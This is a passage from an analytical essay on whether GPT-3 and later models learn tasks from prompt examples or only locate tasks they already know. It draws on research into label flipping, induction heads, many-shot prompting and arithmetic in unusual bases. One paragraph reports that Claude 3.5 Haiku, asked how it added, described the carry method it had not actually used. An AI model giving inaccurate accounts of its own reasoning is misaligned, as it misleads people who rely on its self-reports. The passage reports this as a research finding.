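|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 13 billion | 0.9 | 6.6 | 27.3 |
| 175 billion | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

Each score is based on 10,000 words, so sampling error hardly matters. Brown and colleagues concluded that larger models make "increasingly efficient use of in-context information", and reported similar behaviour on many other tasks. Scores also improved when the prompt described the task in words.

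How strongly these numbers support that conclusion depends on how gains are measured. In percentage points, GPT-3 gained far more than the 13-billion-parameter model from the first example and about the same from the other 99. In odds, the first example multiplied the chances of a correct answer by about 9 for GPT-3 and about 8 for the smaller model, and the other 99 multiplied them by 2.5 for GPT-3 and 5.3 for the smaller model. By that measure, GPT-3 had a higher score before seeing any examples but did not use them more efficiently.

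When nostalgebraist found this plot, he called it more impressive than the other one. He took it to show that combining a larger model with examples brings more than the sum of the two separate gains. He thought this would interest someone who cared about benchmark scores, but he had trouble seeing what it meant for a model's understanding of language.

### Learning a task or locating it

The plots show that examples help, but not how. One explanation is that GPT-3 learned how to learn during training, and the examples then teach it a task that it could not do before. This is meta-learning in the strict sense. The other explanation, which people came to call task location, is that GPT-3 can already do the task and the examples only show it which of its abilities to use. nostalgebraist drew the same distinction, between "knowing how to do it" and "knowing we are doing it right now".

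Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognized tasks it had seen in training. They explained in a footnote that their term "meta-learning" was meant to cover both cases, and they listed the uncertainty among the paper's limitations. They described a spectrum from having seen the same kind of example in training to learning a skill entirely from the prompt. In their view, translation clearly had to be learned in training, while unscrambling words and using invented ones were the most likely to be learned from the prompt.

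The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the prompt.

| Change | Meta-learning in the strict sense | Task location |
|---|---|---|
| More examples | Scores keep rising while the examples contain new information about the task | Scores rise quickly and level off once the task is clear |
| Wrong labels | Scores fall, and the model follows a consistent error | Scores hardly change if the task is still recognisable |
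| An instruction instead of examples | Works badly if words cannot convey the rule fully | Can work as well as examples |
| A task unlike anything in training | The model can learn it | The model fails |

Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma gave task location a mathematical form in "An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" (2021). In simplified notation, the probability that a model gives to an answer y is

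p(y | x, E) = Σ p(y | x, t) · p(t | E)

where x is the question, E the set of examples, and the sum runs over all the tasks t that the model picked up in training. The examples affect only p(t | E), the probability that the current task is t. They do nothing to p(y | x, t), which is how well the model performs the task once it has found it.

If the right task starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each example is ten times more probable under it than under the alternatives, the odds are even after three examples and 1,000 to 1 after six. A seventh example would barely change the probability that the task is the right one. nostalgebraist objected to the fifty examples in the arithmetic prompts on much the same grounds.

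The formula does not completely separate the explanations, though, because one of the "tasks" in the sum could be as general as applying whatever rule connects the example inputs to their outputs. A model that located that task would be learning in any ordinary sense of the word.

### gwern's case for meta-learning

gwern thought that something of this general kind had happened. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he writes that GPT-2 had learned to do common language tasks, whereas GPT-3 had learned to follow directions and to pick up new tasks from a few examples. He regards the network's attention mechanism as a set of "fast weights", temporary settings that the prompt changes while the parameters stay fixed.

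To explain how training could produce this, gwern starts from the idea that a large network contains many smaller models competing to predict the text. A model that memorises sums is simpler than one that can add, and it does well at first. But the internet contains too many sums to memorise, so adding eventually becomes the simplest way to predict them all. He extends the argument to procedures in general. Training texts contain countless procedures that differ slightly from one text to the next, and learning each one separately becomes impractical. A model that can work out the procedure from the text it is given then has the lowest loss. He suspects that GPT-2 was too small for this, or had not trained for long enough.

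*The Scaling Hypothesis* also cites results from reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained a robot hand in millions of randomly varied simulations, and its control network learned to probe each new environment and adjust to it. Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind had observed similar behaviour in networks with memory that trained on a series of related tasks, regardless of their exact architecture, and said "you can't avoid this happening". Unlike GPT-3, these systems were rewarded according to how well they adapted to each new environment. Next-word prediction rewards adapting only where it helps to predict the text, and it is hard to say how often it does in web pages.

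The paper's best evidence that GPT-3 learned from its prompt was the word puzzles. GPT-3 could rarely solve them without examples, and they were artificial enough that they were unlikely to be in the training data. Brown and colleagues therefore thought that the model seemed to learn them from the examples, though they could not be certain. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post wondered how it did this. The model receives a scrambled word as five or six unusual tokens and the intact word as one or two, and the tokens do not directly contain the word's spelling.

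GPT-3 almost always failed at one of the puzzles, recovering a word spelled backwards, even with examples. It succeeded 0.09% of the time with no examples, 0.48% with one and 0.44% with a hundred. A person would find this rule easier than most of the others. If GPT-3 had a general ability to learn rules from examples, that ability did not extend to this rule, perhaps because GPT-3 processes text as tokens rather than individual letters.

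### nostalgebraist's case against the term

In a later review of his post, nostalgebraist wrote that the "meta-learning" label had "caused a lot of confusion" and had made little sense from the start. He had originally argued that a test of learning should use something the model cannot already know. On a familiar task such as ordinary arithmetic, examples might improve the model's performance only by helping it recognise the task. He suggested testing invented versions of arithmetic in which the usual symbols have different meanings. He thought a model that could learn these from a prompt would have a general ability for abstract reasoning, which would be remarkable in a language model.

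nostalgebraist also thought the paper had neglected its best evidence. Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which a little sister gets excited and starts doing "these crazy farduddles". GPT-3 could not have learned the word's meaning in training. He compared the test to tests linguists use with children, and was puzzled that the paper reported only six attempts, all successful, when it gave dozens of less interesting tasks large samples and curves for every model size.

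Some commenters thought the rise from zero-shot to few-shot scores proved that GPT-3 had learned from the examples in its prompt. One argued that since the parameters do not change, the improvement must happen while the model reads the prompt, so the model must have a general ability to detect patterns. The improvement does happen then, but so would task location, so the timing does not establish that the model has this ability.

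### Prompts without examples

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell argued in "Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" that task location was usually the better description. They re-examined translation from French to English, which is usually measured with BLEU, a score based on how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. On one version of BLEU, Brown and colleagues had reported 22.4 for their 13-billion-parameter model with no examples, 31.4 with one and 38.3 with 64.

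But the wording of the prompt had changed along with the number of examples. The zero-shot prompt was a question asking for the translation of a sentence, while the few-shot prompts used pairs of sentences joined by an equals sign. Reynolds and McDonell tried a simpler zero-shot prompt, with "French:" before the original sentence and "English:" before the space for the translation. With this prompt, a model that they took to be the same one scored about 33, higher than the published one-shot result, and adding ten examples in that format made almost no difference. Another of their zero-shot prompts, which introduced the translation as the work of a masterful translator, did about as well.

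They also found that a single example could lower the scores. The model sometimes treated the example as part of a continuing text and copied content from it into the next translation, which would be surprising if examples only taught the model the task.

Their evidence has limits. Even the best zero-shot score was below the 38.3 that the GPT-3 paper reports with 64 examples, but the gap is hard to interpret because Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce the paper's scores exactly. French translation is also the most favourable case for task location, because nobody supposed that GPT-3 learned French from its prompt. A commenter reported a similar result on a task with less obvious precedents, sorting lists of five integers. GPT-3 sorted them correctly 28% of the time after a plain description, 50% after ten examples and 76% after a prompt with no examples that imitated the documentation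 of a Python program. That last prompt added no information about how to sort, so GPT-3 must already have had the ability. The same commenter had argued against the "meta-learning" framing elsewhere but still thought GPT-3 capable of meta-learning, because it plainly picks up new information from a prompt, such as the personality of a character in a story.

### Random and reversed labels

In "Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues changed the examples themselves. They tested six models, ranging from one with 774 million parameters to GPT-3, on a total of 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. In one condition they replaced every example's correct label with a random one from the same set of labels, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative".

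Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts with no examples. Scores dropped further when Min and colleagues took the example texts from an unrelated source, replaced the labels with random English words, or removed the pairing of text and label altogether. The examples helped mainly by showing the models the kind of text, the possible answers and the format.

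This result is what task location predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were learning each task from its examples. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so the examples are uninformative and do not contradict what the model knows. A sensible learner with a strong prior opinion about film reviews would ignore such labels too. Yoo, Kim and colleagues also showed in "Ground-Truth Labels Matter" (2022) that the averages hide differences between tasks.

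Wei, Wei and colleagues removed this ambiguity in "Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently" (2023) by reversing the labels in the prompt. They marked every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive", then scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that learned from the examples would do worse than chance. Small models mostly answered as before. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3, fell from about 90% to about 23%, which means it followed the reversed labels most of the time.

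In a second experiment they replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". The model can recognise from the texts that it should sort reviews, but it can learn which label goes with which kind of review only from the examples. Large models did this much better than small ones. Instruction tuning (training on many tasks phrased as requests) improved the models' performance with meaningless labels but made them less likely to follow reversed ones.

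Pan, Gao and colleagues then measured both processes on the same models, including GPT-3, in "What In-Context Learning 'Learns' In-Context" (2023). They used random labels to isolate task recognition and abstract symbols to isolate task learning. Recognition worked in small models and improved little with model size or more examples, while learning appeared in larger models and improved with both. The SuperGLUE averages from 2020 show roughly the same pattern, with an initial gain of similar size in every model and later gains that are greater in larger models. These averages mix many effects, but the pattern suggests that both explanations were partly true of GPT-3 and that learning already accounted for a larger share of the gain in larger models.

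### Induction heads

Researchers at Anthropic looked for the mechanism inside the network. In "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that look back at earlier tokens and carry information forward from some of them. They concentrated on a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Varga", and later the word "Ms" appears again. The circuit works in two steps:

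1. A head in an early layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The position of "Varga" now carries the information that "Ms" came just before.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, takes the current token "Ms" and searches for earlier positions with a matching record. It finds "Varga" and raises the probability of that word as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. It also works on random token sequences that were not in the model's training data, so it does not rely on any learned facts about Ms Varga.

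Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 500th token of a text and its loss on the 50th. This difference grew abruptly early in training, when induction heads formed, and the overall loss curve has a visible bump at that point. Single-layer models showed no such change unless the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer could do what normally takes two. In small models, removing the induction heads eliminated most in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads and the change in in-context learning appeared together.

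The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens settled at about 0.4 nats in models of very different sizes. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely options, is therefore about a third lower at the 500th token. Larger models predict better throughout a text, but on this measure they do not gain more from a long context, which is a reason not to read too much into the steep curve for the symbol-removal task.

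Classifying reviews is much more complex than copying names. But Olsson and colleagues found that some attention heads that copy also match text that is only similar, such as a phrase and its translation, or lines that follow the same pattern in a made-up classification task. If this is how few-shot prompting works, gwern was right that training produces a general procedure for using the prompt, but the procedure is much simpler than the word "learning" suggests.

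Later work found another component that fits task location better. In "Function Vectors in Large Language Models" (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues showed that a few attention heads condense the examples into a single list of numbers. When they gave the model a prompt with no examples and added the list for antonyms to its internal signals, it produced antonyms. The list picks out an ability the model already has. In "Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared the heads that carry these lists with induction heads in 12 models. Removing the heads that carry the lists hurt few-shot performance more, especially in larger models. Many of them had been induction heads earlier in training, so the simple copying circuit may be a step towards the more abstract one.

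### Functions no model has seen

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues avoided the question of what a model already knows by training new ones from scratch, in "What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?" (2022). Their transformers never saw any language. Each prompt was a list of inputs and outputs for a randomly chosen function, for example

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

with new weights w every time. The model had to predict the output for a further input. Twenty examples are enough to determine the twenty weights exactly, and the trained model did almost as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for such problems. It also handled decision trees and small neural networks.

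Garg and colleagues showed that a model that only located the most similar function from its training would have made much larger errors, so their network was learning from examples in a strict sense. But they had trained it only on this kind of problem. Their result shows that a transformer can be trained to learn from examples, but not whether training on web text gives it that ability.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found when each explanation holds in such a model. In "Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression", they limited the number of different functions in the training data. With few functions, the model behaved as the formula for task location predicts. It identified which of the training functions the examples came from, and it failed on new ones. Above a threshold on the order of ten thousand functions, it began to solve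 new problems about as well as old ones. This supports the core of gwern's argument, that enough variety makes learning a general method easier than storing the cases. Nobody can count the "tasks" in GPT-3's training data in the same way, and the data may be above the threshold for some kinds of task and below it for others.

### Hundreds of examples

The 2020 plots stop at 32 or 100 examples because no more would fit in GPT-3's context window. By 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could process a million tokens. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues used it in "Many-Shot In-Context Learning" (2024) to try prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples.

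Accuracy on many tasks kept rising well beyond the number of examples covered by the old plots. When the researchers permuted the sentiment labels, the model did badly with a few examples because it kept to the labels' usual meanings. With hundreds of examples, it came close to its accuracy on ordinary labels. A learner with a strong prior should behave this way, so an experiment with 16 examples can miss learning that would appear with 500.

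Some results did not support the view that GPT-3 learned from its examples. Translation into Kurdish improved by only about 4.5% when the number of examples rose from one to nearly a thousand, although the model presumably had less prior knowledge of Kurdish than of French. On some tasks, scores declined after a certain number of examples. On difficult mathematics problems, a prompt containing other problems without solutions could work as well as one with solutions. Such a prompt could not show the model how to solve the problems, though it could still indicate what sort of text the model was processing.

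"In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models" (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy on classification tasks with many categories kept rising up to about two thousand examples. It suggested another explanation for the gains, which seemed to come mostly from looking up examples that resembled the question. Most of the benefit remained when the model could connect each part of the prompt only to nearby examples. A model that works this way takes new information from its prompt without forming a rule.

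### Theory and tests in 2025

Google researchers Dherin, Munn and colleagues offered an exact sense in which a prompt changes a network in "Learning Without Training" (2025). In a simplified transformer layer, attention produces a vector, which the layer then multiplies by a matrix of parameters W. Let a be this vector for the question alone and a′ the vector for the same question after some examples. Then

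W a′ = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / (aᵀ a)

So adding the examples has the same effect as leaving them out and changing W by ΔW. This gives gwern's "fast weights" a precise meaning. The identity does not show that the change is useful, because it holds for any text in the prompt, including nonsense, and ΔW differs for every question.

Park, Lee and colleagues reported more direct signs of learning in "ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations" (2025). They placed ordinary words on a grid in an arrangement unrelated to their usual meanings, then gave a Llama model long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. As the sequence grew longer, the arrangement of the model's internal representations of the words changed to match the grid.

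Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared learning from context with fine-tuning in "On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning" (2025). They wrote sets of invented facts using nonsense words, so that the models could not already know them. Given the same facts, models generalised more flexibly when the facts were in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on them. For example, they were better at reversing a stated relation or combining two statements into a conclusion. Fine-tuned models could still reverse relations in some cases where the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues also had the model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt, and adding these to the fine-tuning data improved generalisation after fine-tuning.

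That complicates nostalgebraist's preference for fine-tuning, which was based on tasks where the model already had the knowledge it needed. Fine-tuning may work well for bringing out that knowledge but poorly for adding new facts that the model has to reason with.

de Wynter addressed the dispute head-on in "Is In-Context Learning Learning?" (2025). He argued that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, which requires only that performance on a task improves with examples drawn from it, and that how well it works is a question for experiments. He tested four models on nine formal tasks, such as recognising whether a string follows a given pattern, and varied the number of examples, the style of the prompt and the difference between the examples and the test questions. Accuracy rose with more examples, and the choice of model and wording then mattered less. But the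 models relied on regularities in the prompt and often did worse when the test questions came from a different distribution. Their accuracy also varied a great deal between tasks that are formally alike. A learner that had grasped the underlying rules should not have found one so much harder than another.

### What remains of each explanation

Task location still better explains most of what few-shot prompting did for GPT-3 on standard benchmarks. It accounts for the chance-level WiC score after the first example, the French translations without examples, and the small drop in performance with random labels. The stronger claim, that examples only ever point to a task the model already knows, is false, because larger models follow reversed and meaningless labels, which they could only have learned from the prompt.

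gwern was right that ordinary training on text can produce general ways of learning from context, and that they grow stronger with scale. The evidence is much thinner for a single all-purpose learner inside the model. The 2020 results on reversed words were already a reason to doubt it, and de Wynter's uneven results on similar tasks are another. As for the name, nostalgebraist had a fair complaint: a term that covers both learning a task and recognising one encourages readers to assume the more exciting of the two.

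## What the arithmetic results showed

People who disagreed over whether GPT-3 learned from its prompt argued in the most detail about arithmetic. Brown and colleagues used arithmetic problems to test whether the model could work out an answer on the spot. nostalgebraist called arithmetic "a really bad choice" for this test, while a commenter on his post thought the same scores were among the most revolutionary results of the decade.

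### Sums of two to five digits

For each kind of problem, Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random cases and accepted only exact answers. A typical prompt was "What is 98 plus 45?" followed by a blank for the answer. In the few-shot condition, fifty solved problems of the same kind came before the question. The table gives GPT-3's percentage of correct answers.

| Problem | No examples | One example | Fifty examples |
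|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 |

With fifty examples, GPT-3 also got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, and 21.3% of short calculations such as (2 × 4) × 6.

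Smaller models could hardly add at all. Their scores on two-digit addition were:

| Parameters | No examples | One example | Fifty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

Two-digit addition appeared somewhere between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Three-digit addition appeared at a larger size, since the 13-billion-parameter model got only 8.4% of those sums right when given fifty examples.

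The three models from 2.7 to 13 billion parameters added better after one example than after fifty. For the largest of them, the difference is 17.5 points, nearly twelve standard errors, so it is not chance. The other 49 examples therefore did not teach these models to add. For GPT-3 itself, the other 49 made almost no difference on two-digit sums but roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer on three- and four-digit sums.

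Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers. They searched the training data for their three-digit problems, written with symbols or with the words "plus" and "minus", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling memorised answers.

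The check is convincing for three-digit addition. The search would have missed sums written in other ways, such as in a spreadsheet, but there are about a million possible three-digit additions, and the web is very unlikely to contain most of them in any form. The check is less convincing for two-digit addition, which has only about 10,000 possible problems. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of such answers in the space it would need for a general method of addition. A perfect score on two-digit sums could therefore come from memorisation, so the three-digit scores are better evidence that GPT-3 could calculate.

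### Scrambled and invented words

The word puzzles were meant to be further from anything in the training data. Besides removing stray characters and reversing words, there were three in which GPT-3 had to put letters back in order:

| Puzzle | Example | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters moved from the end to the beginning | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
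| All letters scrambled except the first and last | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| All letters scrambled except the first two and last two | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |

These scores rose fairly smoothly with model size. The puzzles are also harder than they look, because the model has to find a real word that fits the letters and cannot unscramble them by a fixed rule.

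One of the puzzles was not entirely new, though. A text that spread by email in 2003 claimed that people can easily read words when only the inner letters are scrambled, and demonstrated this with a whole paragraph. But of the three kinds of scrambling, GPT-3 did worst on this one, so earlier exposure to it cannot have helped much.

*Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reported that a later model, GPT-4, could restore scrambled text almost perfectly. The test used whole sentences, where neighbouring words give clues that GPT-3 did not have, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

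Only five of the six successes that nostalgebraist counted with invented words such as "farduddle" were GPT-3's, because a person wrote the first sentence as an example for the rest. A model that succeeded 55% of the time would still get all five right about one time in twenty.

The sentences are also an easy test of meaning. Given the definition of a "Burringo" as a car with very fast acceleration, GPT-3 wrote about a father who drives one to work every day, which would suit any car. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it wrote that "we screeghed at each other for several minutes" before going out for ice cream. It used the word as a past-tense verb but misspelled it. These examples show that GPT-3 could use a new word from its prompt grammatically, and nostalgebraist was right that a larger sample would have been more useful than another benchmark.

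### The dilemma

nostalgebraist was willing to assume that GPT-3 really calculated its sums. He then described two ways in which it might do so, and thought that both probably played some part:

- GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic from all the related numbers in its training text, and applied it to the problems much as a person would.
- GPT-3 had a generic ability to work out abstract systems, and arithmetic was only one of them. With suitable examples, it could also pick up a "fake arithmetic" in which + and − had other meanings.

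If GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic, the examples in the prompt should hardly matter. Nobody would need to tell such a model that + has its usual meaning, because it could not do the task under any other. nostalgebraist asked what a fiftieth example could add after the first forty-nine. He could think only of "trollish" possibilities, such as a system exactly like addition except that 52 means 37.

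If GPT-3 could infer arbitrary systems, the examples would matter a great deal, since they would show which system was in use. But such inference would be a general reasoning ability unrelated to language, and he saw little reason to expect it in a model trained on text. He doubted that Brown and colleagues meant to claim GPT-3 had this ability, because they would surely have emphasized it more.

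The argument is good, but it overlooks that later examples can give a model a little information about how reliable the text is, even if the model already knows how to add. On the web, a question about a sum might be followed by a joke, a wrong answer or another question. Fifty correct answers in a row suggest that the writer gets sums right. This could explain why GPT-3 kept improving at three- and four-digit sums after the first example, though not why smaller models got worse.

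### Replies from the thread

One commenter thought the large gain from zero-shot to few-shot scores on three-digit sums made the general-reasoning explanation almost certain, but task location would also produce such a gain. The commenter also noticed that four- and five-digit scores improved with examples but stayed low, and wondered whether 500 examples would raise them if the context window could hold that many.

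The commenter also proposed training a randomly initialized network of GPT-3's size for a few steps on a few hundred sums, then testing it on new ones. Success would mean that large transformers can reason without having learned any language, but failure would prove little, since the ability might come from learning language. The experiment would probably have failed, because a few hundred sums are very unlikely to be enough to teach such a network arithmetic.

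Another commenter argued that it took fewer assumptions to credit GPT-3 with a general reasoning ability than to suppose it had learned some arithmetic and some skill with words but no general reasoning. A general ability would explain its results on arithmetic, invented words and analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. GPT-3 got 65.2% of the analogy questions right when given examples, compared with 57% for the average applicant. The commenter also suspected that people think general reasoning is extremely hard to achieve because it is so useful, although being useful doesn't make something difficult. It might be no harder than recognising images or playing chess.

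nostalgebraist answered that he had been talking about formal systems with no relation to English, so the analogies and invented words were beside the point. He allowed that the word puzzles might be relevant.

GPT-3's failures are also a problem for the simplicity argument. Anyone who understands how to add three-digit numbers can add five-digit numbers by repeating the same steps, but GPT-3's score dropped from 80% to 9%. Its failure to restore reversed words is a similar problem. A defender of general reasoning has to explain such failures with further assumptions about what held GPT-3 back, which makes the explanation less simple.

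### How tokens get in the way

gwern had a good candidate for what held it back. A footnote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that the arithmetic scores "greatly understate" what GPT-3 could do, because of the way it receives numbers. Most numbers of up to three digits have a token of their own, but longer numbers usually consist of several tokens, and the split can fall in different places. One five-digit number might arrive as two digits and then three, another as three and then two. The model then has to add digits that do not line up.

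According to gwern, writing the numbers with commas made GPT-3 markedly better at five-digit addition. This makes sense, since commas make numbers split into tokens at the same places every time. He thought the way text is split into tokens also explained much of the poor performance on scrambled words. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on what language models can do, also lists the unpredictable splitting of large numbers as one cause of errors.

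GPT-3 also had to write its answer from left to right, which made addition harder. People add from right to left because each digit can depend on a carry from the digits to its right. To write the first digit of a five-digit sum, the model had to work out all the carries without writing them down.

These points suggest that GPT-3 may have understood more about addition than its five-digit scores show. But they do not decide between the two explanations, because poor tokenization would hinder a model that had learned ordinary arithmetic as much as one that could learn any arithmetic. The survey also reports that models' success at arithmetic depends strongly on how often the numbers appear in training text, which tokenization does not explain. GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, although it did poorly on large numbers in general. This suggests that it relied a good deal on familiarity with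 particular sums, alongside any general method.

### The made-up arithmetic test

When the commenter who argued from simplicity asked for evidence against general reasoning, nostalgebraist described the experiment he would do first. He would compare GPT-3's performance on real arithmetic with its performance on various made-up arithmetics. If a general ability explained its success, he expected three results:

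- It would do about as well on made-up arithmetic as on the real kind, or only a bit worse.
- At the very least, it would do far better than random guessing.
- Its score on a made-up system would depend more on how simple the system was than on how closely it resembled real arithmetic.

The commenter agreed that the test would provide some evidence and suggested stating in the prompt that "@" was a made-up operation, giving examples such as 3@7 = 8 and 4@4 = 3, and asking for 2@7. The explanation was needed because ordinary arithmetic would otherwise be a reasonable assumption. The commenter also thought that nobody should expect more of GPT-3 than of a ten- or eleven-year-old.

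dxu objected that many people would fail. Questions of this sort are common in intelligence tests because people differ in how well they answer them, and nobody concludes that those who do badly cannot reason. This is a fair warning against reading too much into a low score. But nostalgebraist wanted to compare the score on made-up arithmetic with the same model's score on the real thing. An adult who adds perfectly and cannot work out what "@" means has presumably learned addition at school as a particular skill. If GPT-3 showed the same pattern, the natural conclusion would be that it had learned addition as a particular skill too, whatever else it could do.

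### Addition in other bases

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) published a test much like this one. They took eleven tasks that language models did well and changed a basic assumption of each, such as the number base in arithmetic. In base 9, the number after 8 is written 10. The sum 45 + 38 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, because 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over.

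They gave four models 1,000 two-digit additions in each base, with the base stated in the prompt and no examples. The percentages of correct answers, without any request to reason step by step, were:

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
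| PaLM 2 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |

A model might fail at addition because it ignored the instruction about the base. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked for the number that comes after a given number, which is easy for anyone who understands the base. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time in base 9 and at least 91% in the other unusual bases, so it mostly understood the base but still could not add in it reliably. The other models often failed this check, so their addition errors may partly reflect a failure to understand the base.

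By the standards nostalgebraist set in 2020, these results count against general reasoning. No model did nearly as well in every other base as in base 10, although GPT-4 scored far above random guessing in all of them. His remaining prediction contrasted simplicity with resemblance to real arithmetic, but neither explains the scores. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10 and no more complicated than the others, yet they were usually the hardest. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the models had probably seen much more of them. Wu and colleagues point out that performance mainly followed how common a base is.

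The researchers also looked at how much examples help, which bears directly on the dilemma. This time they asked GPT-4 to reason step by step and gave it examples that showed the working as well as the answer.

| Examples in the prompt | Base 9 | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.6 | 98.2 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 79.7 | 99.9 |
| 8 | 85.8 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 88.4 | 99.9 |

Examples barely improved GPT-4's score in base 10, as nostalgebraist would have expected of a model that had learned ordinary arithmetic. In base 9, they more than doubled its score, which kept rising well after the first example. So GPT-4 could learn a good deal about an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic from its prompt, though it never became as reliable as in base 10.

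This was still not quite the test he had proposed, because the prompts stated the rule instead of leaving the model to infer it, and base 9 is rare rather than invented. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bases may differ in difficulty, since sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average and base 11 needs an extra digit. All four models had also been trained further after learning to predict text, so their results are only indirect evidence about GPT-3.

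The gap between the bases grew with longer numbers. Without examples, GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues take the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. It seems more likely that GPT-4 has a well-practised procedure for base 10, since it could hardly have memorised all 81 million four-digit sums.

They also considered dxu's question of whether people would do any better. They guessed that people might do worse in an unfamiliar base if they had to answer quickly, but could manage with enough time. They did not test this.

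A 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, "Do PhD-Level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?", kept the base the same but replaced the digits with other symbols, such as "y" for 7. This doesn't change the rules of addition. The models got between 73.8% and 99.8% of ordinary sums right, but no more than 7.5% of the sums with substituted symbols. The drop looks more dramatic than it is, because some of the numbers had as many as twenty digits and small errors compound over an answer that long. Even so, a system that had grasped addition as an abstract rule should have done much better with the new symbols.

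### How language models add

Other researchers have looked inside models to see how they arrive at a sum. The best-known of these studies is "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59 and found two processes running side by side:

1. One process estimated the rough size of the answer, somewhere near 92.
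2. The other worked out the last digit. A component that responded to numbers ending in 6 and 9 indicated that the sum must end in 5.

Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95, the only number near the estimate that ends in 5. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned from people's writing how to explain addition, but had learned to add in a different way.

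The component for last digits was active both in problems written as sums and when the model predicted the year in which a journal volume had appeared, which required adding the volume number to the journal's starting year. So the model had learned something more general than a list of answers, and could use it wherever a text called for addition. But the component was specific to base 10. It would push the model toward the wrong last digit in base 9, where the sum of 6 and 8 ends in 5 instead of 4.

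Studies of other models suggest something similar. In "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found many neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or one that leaves a particular remainder. The models gave the answer that fit enough of these patterns. One of the models was GPT-J, a plain language model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, about the size of one of the smaller models in the GPT-3 paper.

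*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on adding numbers of up to nine digits. The researchers chose arithmetic because they expected a model that did it well to have learned general rules, and they concluded that Gemma had not. They gave it two solved problems of the same length before each question and found that further examples made only a marginal difference. This is what nostalgebraist had predicted for a model that already knows what addition is.

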